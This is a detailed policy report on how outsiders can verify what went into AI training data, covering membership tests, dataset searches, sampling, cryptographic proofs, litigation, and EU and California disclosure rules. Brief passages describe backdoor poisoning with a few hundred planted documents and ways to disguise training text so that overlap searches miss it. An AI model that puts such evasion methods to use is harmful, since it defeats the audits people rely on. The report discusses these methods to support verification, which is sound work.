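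Researchers often score these tests by the chance that a randomly chosen training document ranks above a randomly chosen document that wasn't in the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Some early tests scored about 0.8, but the researchers had compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it, so a test could do well by telling old text from new. Later work showed that programs with no access to the model could beat the published tests on several of these comparisons.

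Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the tests were weak or there was little to detect. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to one billion parameters, to run one of the strongest tests known. The test beat guessing, but its score stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. It did better when a model saw its data more than once. For one small model, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

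The best evidence so far comes from a randomised experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They added to the data one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The institute's own model had been trained on the same data in the same order, without the added documents, so it served as a nearly ideal reference model that no real outsider would have.

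For documents that the model had seen once, the test caught 3.8% at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents it had not seen. Tests without a reference model never caught more than 1.6%. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It caught 6% of papers that the model had seen once and 79% of those it had seen eight times, although there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher repetition levels. OLMo 2 1B is small by current standards, so these rates may not apply to larger models.

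A test like this can mislead even when its false-alarm rate sounds low. Suppose that 1% of all books are in a model's training data, and that a test flags 10% of those books and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 books, 1,000 are in the data, and the test flags 100 of them. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 books that are not. A flagged book therefore has a 100 in 1,090 chance, or about 9%, of having been in the data. For a book that the test does not flag, the chance falls only from 1% to about 0.9%.

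The test in this example is better than the one Banaei and colleagues measured. At their detection rate, if one document in 500 were in the data, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms.

The conclusion a tester can draw depends heavily on what they knew beforehand. If other evidence, such as a list of the developer's sources, had already put the chance at 50%, a positive result from the same imaginary test would raise it to about 91%. So a disclosure that is too general to answer an author's question can still make a later test much more informative.

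Tests also work far better on collections, because small effects add up over many documents. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But each pair needs a similar document that the developer definitely didn't use, and even a newspaper with thousands of articles may have few of those if it has published nearly everything it has written. The 13-pair result also depended on the nearly ideal reference model. With an earlier version of OLMo that anyone could download, the test needed 87 pairs.

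The comparison documents matter because training on some papers made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen. This general improvement was almost twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper. Without a fair comparison, a publisher could wrongly conclude that a developer had trained on its articles when the developer had used only those of its competitors. Testing a larger collection of articles would not correct this error.

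Outsiders also need the model's token probabilities, which Ahmed and colleagues could not get from the chatbots they tested. Trying both extraction and membership tests may be worthwhile where possible, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect it with a membership test.

### Marker texts

An author can make it easier to detect whether a model trained on a text by inserting a unique marker before publishing it, such as a random string of characters or a statistical pattern in the wording that readers won't notice. If a model later predicts the marker unusually well, it almost certainly trained on the text, because the marker appears nowhere else. The author can also generate similar markers, keep them private, and check that the model does not predict them just as well. This lets the author calculate the test's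 false-alarm rate, which ordinary membership tests don't allow.

Markers can't help with anything already published. A model is unlikely to retain a detectable trace of a string that appears only once in its training data, so the author would need to repeat the marker across many pages, and software that removes duplicated text may then delete it. Shen and colleagues see the main technical problem as making a marker that survives a developer's attempts to remove it but is still easy to detect. Even a successful marker only shows that the developer used the pages that carried it.

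### Searching the data

An inspector who has the dataset can search it directly, which avoids the uncertainty of inferring its contents from a model. The usual method counts a text as present if the data contains some run of consecutive tokens from it. Developers use this method to check for test questions in their training data, though they disagree on how long the run should be. Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3, while OpenAI used 50 characters for GPT-4.

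Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed that a model can learn a text that such a search would not find. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token passages that it could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of them.

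The researchers checked a random sample of the leftover passages and found that near-copies of every one were still in the data. When they deleted anything that shared even five tokens in a row with a passage, the new model could complete only about 1%, and more of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no sign that the model had invented a complex passage independently.

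But a dishonest developer could exploit the gap by training on disguised test questions, then truthfully reporting that a search had found no overlap. In another experiment, the team took short texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a tweet and a blog post, and fine-tuned the models on scrambled versions that shared no long run of tokens with the originals. Some of the models then reproduced the originals word for word, and larger models were generally better at this. An attacker could use the same method to hide planted text.

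This result also weakens the recitation test as evidence. If a model completes a newspaper article, it has learned the wording somewhere, but the newspaper's own page may not be in the dataset. A court or regulator that relies on either method would have to decide what counts as using a text. A translation or close paraphrase may matter to an author as much as an exact copy, but a word search will miss both.

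### Reading a sample

A program can find a known phrase in the documents, but a person may have to judge whether a page describes a dangerous procedure or whether someone wrote it to manipulate a model. Nobody can read ten billion documents, so the inspector has people read a random sample.

If a fraction *p* of the documents are bad, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* random draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*. If 100,000 of ten billion documents are bad, or one in 100,000, the inspector needs about 300,000 draws. At one minute per document, that is 5,000 hours of reading, which would take one person roughly two and a half years of full-time work but is feasible for a large team.

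If an attacker has planted only 250 bad documents, which can be enough to create a backdoor, the inspector needs about 120 million draws. At the same speed, that would take one person about a thousand years. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises a bad document on sight, which is optimistic when the attacker has written it to look ordinary.

Sampling is therefore useful for finding common problems, such as personal information on one page in a thousand, and nearly useless for finding rare ones. If an inspector reads 300,000 documents and finds nothing, the dataset could easily still contain tens of thousands of bad documents. The inspector also has to draw the sample, because a developer that chooses the documents can leave out embarrassing ones.

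### Proofs of training

Cryptographers are working on ways to check a developer's claims without revealing the data. The developer first runs the dataset through a function that turns it into a short code, called a commitment, and publishes the code. Changing a single character in the data would change the code, so the developer can't swap in a different dataset later.

The developer then trains the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. A proof of training shows that a particular training procedure, applied to the committed data, produced this model. Under the formal definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), anyone who can produce a valid proof must have a dataset and a model that the procedure derives from it, and the proof reveals nothing else about either. The paper deals with models built from decision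 trees, which are much simpler than language models.

A proof like this could deal with omissions, which the other methods handle badly. If the committed data is everything that went into the model, the developer cannot have also trained on a secret collection of books. But the proof does not establish where the data came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work in this field assumes the committed data is authentic and relies on trusted sources or additional proofs to establish this. A developer could commit to a library of pirated books and prove that it had trained on exactly those books, and the proof would not reveal that they were pirated.

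Auditors can learn more if they can query the hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer commits to the data and the model's weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the developer would do the calculation privately and release the answer with a proof that it is correct. An author could then get a trustworthy answer about whether their work is in the data, while the rest of the data stayed secret. Defining a match would still be difficult. Shen and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods depend on exactness, so they treat two versions of a passage that differ by one comma as completely different.

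The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. It has to cover every calculation that the developer claims to have done, and training involves many more calculations than running a finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists what makes a proof of training larger, including the gradients (the calculated adjustments to each weight) and the random selection of examples.

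Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proving the full training of a model at the scale of today's language models "prohibitively expensive". They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 23,852 steps in the stage of OLMo's training that Banaei and colleagues repeated would take more than eight months. The real figure would be far higher because each step for a language model involves much more calculation. That stage covered 50 billion tokens, after a main stage of four trillion.

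Liang and colleagues propose a proof that takes less computation because it leaves out training. The developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves what the model scored. In a prototype that covers the main operations, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second.

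This kind of proof can support a membership test, because the developer can prove how well the model predicts a particular text, but the result would have the same weaknesses as other membership tests. It does not certify which data the developer used. The method could also be useful for safety, because an auditor could choose questions about dangerous biology and get a score that the developer could not have faked, without receiving the weights. Someone would still have to show that the developer's customers are using the same model.

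Shen and colleagues also mention secure hardware, where the developer would train inside a protected part of a chip that certifies which program ran and on which data. They list it as a direction for research on modern training, so regulators can't yet rely on it.

### Inspection by courts and regulators

Courts can already order a developer to disclose its files. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another case brought by authors, a US court allowed data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training may search only for exact phrases and miss anything the developer has altered.

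*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much a lawsuit can reveal about a company's data. The *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) names the collections that Anthropic's books came from. In early 2021, one of the company's founders downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from another pirate library, LibGen, and in 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from a third. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The order also quotes internal messages about wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books.

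No test of the model could have uncovered this. A public description that listed "books" as a source would have accurately described both the purchased and the pirated copies, but the judge objected only to the pirated ones. Disclosure for this purpose has to describe the supply chain and name the collections.

The authors who sued could also find out whether the pirated files included their books. Most of the files had titles in their names or came with catalogues of titles and authors, so an expert could match them to the plaintiffs. Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* appeared five times. The settlement let many other authors find out too. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and by the time a judge approved it in July 2026, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*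 (2026). In effect, the authors got an answer to a membership query, but for Anthropic's library rather than its training data.

Anthropic's training data remained partly hidden. Engineers had picked different subsets of the library for different models. During the case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind several models and then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing about it when the judge ruled. The judge wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic", because the company was asking for a ruling in its favour and had more information than it had supplied. A court can thus count secrecy against a company even when it doesn't get the document.

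A court also sees only the evidence the parties bring. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and the judge described software that filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Within three months of the ruling, Ahmed and colleagues were extracting two copyrighted books almost in full from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Lawsuits are slow and require someone with grounds to sue. The authors filed their case in August 2024, more than three years after the first downloads, and the judge's account of those downloads came out the following June. The authors had a financial reason to sue over copyright, but nobody has a similar claim over virology papers that a developer lawfully obtained, so lawsuits are much less likely to reveal whether a filter for hazardous text worked.

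Regulators can act before anyone sues, and some, such as the EU's AI Office, have the power to demand information. But they need people who can understand it. Shen and colleagues think most existing privacy and consumer agencies, which employ few if any AI experts, probably can't check a complaint about data disclosures. Food regulators struggle even though they have many scientists. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later gave up checking labels this way.

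Good records would make an inspector's work easier. An expert could match Anthropic's books to their owners because the books had titles, authors and catalogues. A crawl of the web has nothing comparable unless the developer records where each page came from and which models trained on it. A law requiring developers to keep such records and show them to a regulator on request would make their public statements easier to check without publishing any of the data.

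## The EU's public summaries of training data

The EU's rule on disclosing training data is the most developed, so it is the best test so far of whether developers comply with such rules. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This applies to companies based outside the EU that offer a model there, and to developers that release their models under open-source licences. All providers must fill in a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models.

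The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The Commission says the main aim is to help people exercise their legal rights. It mentions copyright owners first, then people whose personal data developers may have used, companies that want to know how diverse a model's data is before building on the model, researchers, and firms worried about fair competition. Safety is a smaller concern, though the Commission hopes researchers will use the summaries to study risks that come from the data, and it wants developers to describe how they keep out illegal content.

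### What developers have to disclose

The template covers data from every stage of training. The developer first reports the amount of data by ticking one of three bands for each type of content. For text, the bands are less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The upper end of the middle band is 10,000 times its lower end. For images, the bands divide at one million and one billion images, and for audio and video at 10,000 and one million hours. The developer also describes the languages in the data and gives the date it last collected any.

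The next part covers sources, and the detail required depends on the kind of source. Developers must name and link to every large public dataset they used, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. They can describe smaller ones in general terms.

Developers can disclose much less about private data. A developer that has licensed data from copyright owners only has to state that it has done so, and whether the data was text, images or something else. For private datasets from other suppliers, such as data brokers, it only has to name the datasets that are publicly known and can describe the rest in general terms.

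The most demanding field covers websites the developer crawled itself. The developer must name its crawlers, describe how they behave (for example, whether they respect robots.txt and paywalls) and say when they collected the data. It must also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that collected pages from ten million domains would have to list a million, which it could do in a separate file.

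The domain list covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it, which leaves a significant gap. If a developer got a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, the articles count as part of a public dataset, and the newspaper's domain does not have to appear anywhere in the summary.

Developers must also state whether they trained on users' conversations with the model or on data from their other products, and describe those products. The summary must cover synthetic data too, meaning training examples that an AI model generated. Developers must name that model if it is on the market, but otherwise they only need to describe it.

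Finally, developers must describe how they respect copyright owners' opt-outs and how they avoid or remove illegal content, such as child abuse images and terrorist material. A general description of the removal methods is enough.

A developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model in the EU, and must update it every six months if it trains the model further on data that changes the answers in the summary. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 don't need one until 2 August 2027. If the developer of an older model cannot recover some of the information, it can explain the gap instead. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine non-compliant developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

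### The dispute over trade secrets

The European think tank Open Future had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a more demanding template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), the think tank welcomed the Commission's decision to adopt Open Future's categories of data source and to cover every stage of training, but complained that the Commission had "watered down" the detail. Open Future had wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets and more information about licensed data. It also objected that developers could answer questions about data processing with "corporate boilerplate", such as a statement that they had used appropriate filters.

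Its most specific criticism is of the domain list. Open Future had proposed separate lists for text, images and video, each with the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains. The official template requires the top 10% "in a representative manner across all modalities", which a developer could read as allowing one combined list. The sites that supplied most of the images might then not appear. The template also does not explain how to compare one site's text with another site's video, so developers can choose the measure that reveals least.

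The Commission says it asks for less to protect trade secrets, which the Act obliges it to take into account. It requires details only where people need them to exercise their rights, so developers can keep secret the exact mix of their sources and how they select and clean data. The Commission also argued that copyright owners who have licensed their work already know about it, because they signed the agreement. That is reasonable for those owners, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what else the model was trained on.

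Open Future blames industry lobbying for the compromises. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) also questions whether the template threatens any real secrets. Open Future suspects that the major developers all train on more or less everything they can get from the public web, so their domain lists would be nearly identical. If so, the trade-secret argument is weak for domain names. It is stronger for the mix of data, because a competitor could learn from how much weight a developer gives each source. But if the domain lists are that similar, they would also reveal little about how models differ.

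To help people whose sites are not on a list, the Commission recommended that developers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they had taken training content from a particular domain. This voluntary disclosure would be similar to the membership queries that Shen and colleagues describe, but it would cover whole websites rather than single works.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before the release, so it met the deadline. The summary is seven pages long and follows the order of the template.

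OpenAI ticked the highest band for text, images, audio and video. For text, that band covers anything above ten trillion tokens, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI used 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

OpenAI named only one dataset, Common Crawl. It did not say which of the archive's many snapshots it used or how it chose pages from them. It described its other public datasets as "broad, multi-domain text and image datasets", including reference works, scientific material and source code.

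The template requires developers to list the top 10% of domain names, but OpenAI listed only kinds of site, including technical repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites". The Commission is unlikely to have expected only categories, since it set a percentage, with a lower one for small companies, and promised copyright owners a list in its FAQ. OpenAI may still have a defence, because the Commission's explanatory notice describes the domain information as a summary in "narrative form".

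OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, and dated its crawled data from approximately March 2013 to May 2026. The first date is more than two years before OpenAI existed, so either someone else crawled some of this material or the date refers to something other than when OpenAI collected it. OpenAI did not explain the date.

The template's question about licences from copyright owners has two boxes, "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked that. It explained that it enters into "broad partnerships", which may include access to archives as well as the right to show a partner's content to users. It ticked "yes" for private datasets from other third parties, but named none of them and described them only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

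OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on user data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on users' privacy settings and opt-outs. It said it had not used conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself. It did not indicate how much of the training data came from users.

The answer on synthetic data is more informative. OpenAI generated training examples with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and with specialised models, some from other companies. It did not name the specialised models, which it used to produce examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety, especially where other data was scarce.

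OpenAI also says that, to handle opt-outs, it designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt and not to get around paywalls. It used a US government list of notorious piracy sites to help decide which domains to exclude. It is vaguer about illegal content, saying that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and matching against the digital fingerprints of known files. Readers cannot tell which of these OpenAI used for this model or how much content they removed.

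### What a reader can learn from it

A website's owner can learn from the summary which crawler to block and that OpenAI says it will respect the block. The owner could also look for the site in Common Crawl, but without knowing which snapshots OpenAI used or what it filtered out, they could not conclude that the pages were in the training data.

An illustrator such as Boichi would learn that OpenAI used more than a billion images, some from publicly available sources. With a complete list of domains, he could have checked whether the sites where fans repost his drawings were among OpenAI's main sources. He still could not have checked whether his drawings were in the data, because the Commission decided that naming individual works would go beyond a "summary".

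The section on synthetic data gives safety researchers some useful information. Models can pick up odd traits from the models whose answers they learn from, as Engels and Nanda found with Gemini. Someone who discovers a fault in GPT-5.6 now has a reason to look for it in GPT-6 Astra.

The collection date could also have helped researchers test models on questions that were not in the training data, since the simplest way to do this is to write the questions after data collection ended. But OpenAI wrote that "some data" was "collected no later than 6 August 2026". Read literally, this leaves open whether it collected other data after that.

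The researcher will not learn from OpenAI's summary whether the company removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote several times that it had filtered data for "safety" but did not describe what it removed. The template does not require more, because its question about removal covers illegal content, and virology papers are legal. Even a summary that fully complies with the template could therefore omit the data practice that does most to prevent catastrophic misuse. A developer could describe this filtering voluntarily in a field for other information, but OpenAI entered "N/A" there.

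A full domain list might help a little with data poisoning by showing how many of a model's main sources are sites that strangers can edit. But an attacker needs only a few hundred documents, and could plant them on sites far too small to appear on the list.

### How researchers graded the summaries

The most thorough check on these summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) introduced a method that grades each summary on transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade measures how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the usefulness grade measures whether readers can find the document, understand it and act on it.

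To produce the grades, the researchers broke the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gave a contact address and whether that address was more specific than the company's general one. A sufficient answer scored one point, a partly sufficient answer half a point and an insufficient answer nothing. The researchers gave more weight to questions they considered important. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores.

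In January 2026, the highest-scoring summary was for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, with about 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Swiss team had filled in every field, marking those that didn't apply. The summary got full marks for its description of public datasets, a section in which OpenAI had named only Common Crawl.

Apertus was probably much easier to describe than GPT-6 Astra, though. The researchers treated their usefulness questions as not applicable to its sections on private, crawled, user and synthetic data, which suggests the Swiss team had little to report there. A developer that relies on public datasets can name all of them without revealing a business deal. Similarly, Bria AI reported training an image model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little, and it got an A for usefulness.

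The grades are therefore best read as a measure of how well a developer filled in the form, not as legal findings. The researchers treated optional fields as mandatory, so a developer could lose marks even if it did everything the law requires. The weights also depend on the researchers' own judgment. Gahntz works for Mozilla, whose foundation had helped design the stricter template, so the team is not neutral about how much developers should disclose. But OpenAI did leave out the domain names, which readers can see without relying on the grades.

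A high grade does not show that a summary is true, either. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* says the lab assumes that a developer's answers are correct unless the summary contradicts itself. Outsiders have little choice, because they can't easily check what went into a model.

The table gives a selection from *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's public tracker. The lab had graded 64 summaries by early December 2026.

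| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
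| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

On the lab's scale, a C+ means a summary is somewhat transparent or useful but has major limitations, and a D+ means it is inadequate. Ten summaries got at least a B+ on both measures, all from open projects or companies far smaller than Google or OpenAI. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI got higher than a C+ on either measure. OpenAI's six graded summaries all have the same pair of grades, so the company does not seem to have become more forthcoming over time.

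The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found similar problems across many companies. No developer named the specific websites it crawled, and most that used Common Crawl didn't state which version. Some, such as Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so website owners didn't know which ones to block. In its answer on illegal content, xAI didn't mention removing child abuse images.

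### Why more developers now publish summaries

The lab found only five summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect. One was a Microsoft file that resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act. The lab had found 39 by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, and 80 by early December.

The threat of fines probably explains much of the rise up to August. None of the five summaries came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI said in January that they were still working out what the rule required, so the researchers had not overlooked summaries from those two. The leading developers had still published none in March, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026). Open Future suggested in December 2025 that the companies were stalling, each waiting for another to publish the first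 full summary.

New models cannot be the whole explanation, because Google and Mistral released Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models without proper summaries in late 2025 and have since published summaries for them. The legal duty did not change in that time, but the AI Office gained the power to impose penalties.

Companies may also have needed more time, since they saw the final template only nine days before they had to use it. The Swiss AI Initiative, Hugging Face and a Polish volunteer project published their summaries by January, though they probably had simpler data to describe. But a lack of time doesn't explain why OpenAI, with its resources, still gave no domain names a year later.

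After August, new releases and better searching probably account for more of the growth. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out in September. The lab complained that summaries were very hard to find and that it had found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident, so some of the summaries it found later may already have been online in August.

The total of 80 is also a weaker measure of compliance than it seems. Of the 16 summaries that the lab had found but not yet graded in December, 12 came from Microsoft. Several of these describe small research models from 2023 and 2024, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which do not need a summary until August 2027.

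The lab also lists 46 models, up from 20 in August, that it believes should have a summary but could not find one for. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These judgments are preliminary. One summary can cover several models if the answers are identical, and the lab acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a separate one for Sol if Sol is based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has its own. Readers still have to guess whether Luna's summary applies to Sol.

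The largest developers now comply much better with the most basic requirement, which is to publish a summary, but the content of the summaries has improved much less. In August, most summaries got a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness, and the largest developers still get similar grades.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models and request corrective measures. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have when it evaluates the model. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do, and appoint independent experts to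 run the evaluation.

If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep it off the market before finishing its investigation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

These powers are much broader than reviewing a seven-page summary requires, but the AI Office intends to make only limited use of them for summaries. It may verify whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the training data includes particular works, because under the Act it should not carry out a "work-by-work assessment". A copyright owner who suspects that a summary is false would have to go to court or try mediation.

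The AI Office could check some claims without reviewing individual works. It could ask for the crawler's records and compare them with the domain list, or ask which Common Crawl snapshots the developer used. The AI Office's experts could also run membership tests if they had access to the model's weights. The regulation's examples of access do not include training data, but the list is not exhaustive, and the AI Office can demand documents separately.

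Employees may be the best source of information about a false summary, since they can see what the company collected. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel where they can report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have another channel.

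The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He writes that the requests showed it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

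More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and outside testing. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it does not answer that one.

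Some companies may have published summaries in response to the Commission's requests. In early August, the Dublin lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The timing is consistent with a response to the requests, but the Commission has not revealed who received them, and the lab may have found more summaries because it had searched for longer.

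No fine or formal order over a training-data summary had become public by early December. In late November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers were still urging EU leaders to ensure that the Commission followed up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they also want the EU to develop the capacity to verify developers' statements about their own models. By then, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents.

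The AI Office can act fairly easily against a developer that has published nothing, but it will find it harder to decide what to do about one that published a summary on time and replaced the domain names with categories. The Commission's notice is ambiguous on this point, and a fine could lead to a long argument about what "narrative form" means. But if the AI Office accepts such answers, other developers will have little reason to name the websites they used.

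## California's training-data law and the objections to compelled disclosure

California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires less detail from developers than the EU does. xAI still sued to avoid complying on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In *xAI v. Bonta* (Rob Bonta is California's attorney general), the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and doesn't make clear how much it must disclose. If these objections are right, a disclosure law could do more harm than good even if it made AI somewhat safer.

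### What the law requires

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (AGORA, 2024) applies to any person, company, or state or local agency that builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one. Fine-tuning someone else's model counts if it materially changes what the model does or how well it does it. The law covers both free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. It has no exemption for small companies and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Systems used only for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to a federal body.

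Before releasing a system or a substantial update, developers must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on their website. The law lists twelve items that the summary must include. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, their size (a range is enough), the types of data in them, and how they serve the system's purpose. They must state whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or patented material, personal information, or combined data about groups of consumers. They must also state whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, when they collected it and first used it, and whether they used synthetic data.

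On data filtering, California's law goes further than the EU's template, which covers only how developers remove illegal content. A developer that had filtered out text about biological weapons would arguably have to tell Californians that it had modified its data for safety. But it could do so in a sentence, without describing the filter or showing that it worked.

The law doesn't provide a template, name an enforcer, set a penalty or give anyone the job of checking the summaries. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer statute. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money for this. The consumer statute allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The fine would be trivial for a large developer if a court counted each missing summary as one violation, but it could be enormous if the court counted each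 Californian user.

### What developers posted

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published training-data summaries by January 2026, according to *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. OpenAI published a single disclosure for its systems. According to Popular AI, it lists public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The disclosure also dates the start of OpenAI's data collection to around 2018, so someone else probably crawled the pages from 2013 that OpenAI's EU summary covers.

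xAI posted a disclosure too, within a longer document about its safety framework, and named similarly broad groups of data. In its request for a court order against the law, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it calls this a "high-level, limited disclosure" that it made as a precaution. An illustrator such as Boichi might get a source and a range of dates to look into from a summary like these, but not a list of works.

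### Trade secrets

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it, and if its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, all qualify. It gives the example of a model for legal work. Many developers would train one on the courts' websites, but a developer that thought of a less obvious source could have an advantage until its rivals heard about it. xAI also says it takes steps to keep its datasets secret, such as using confidentiality agreements and limiting which employees can see which data.

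The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property. A trade secret loses that status once it is published. Since AB 2013 offers no compensation, xAI concludes that the state cannot enforce it against the company.

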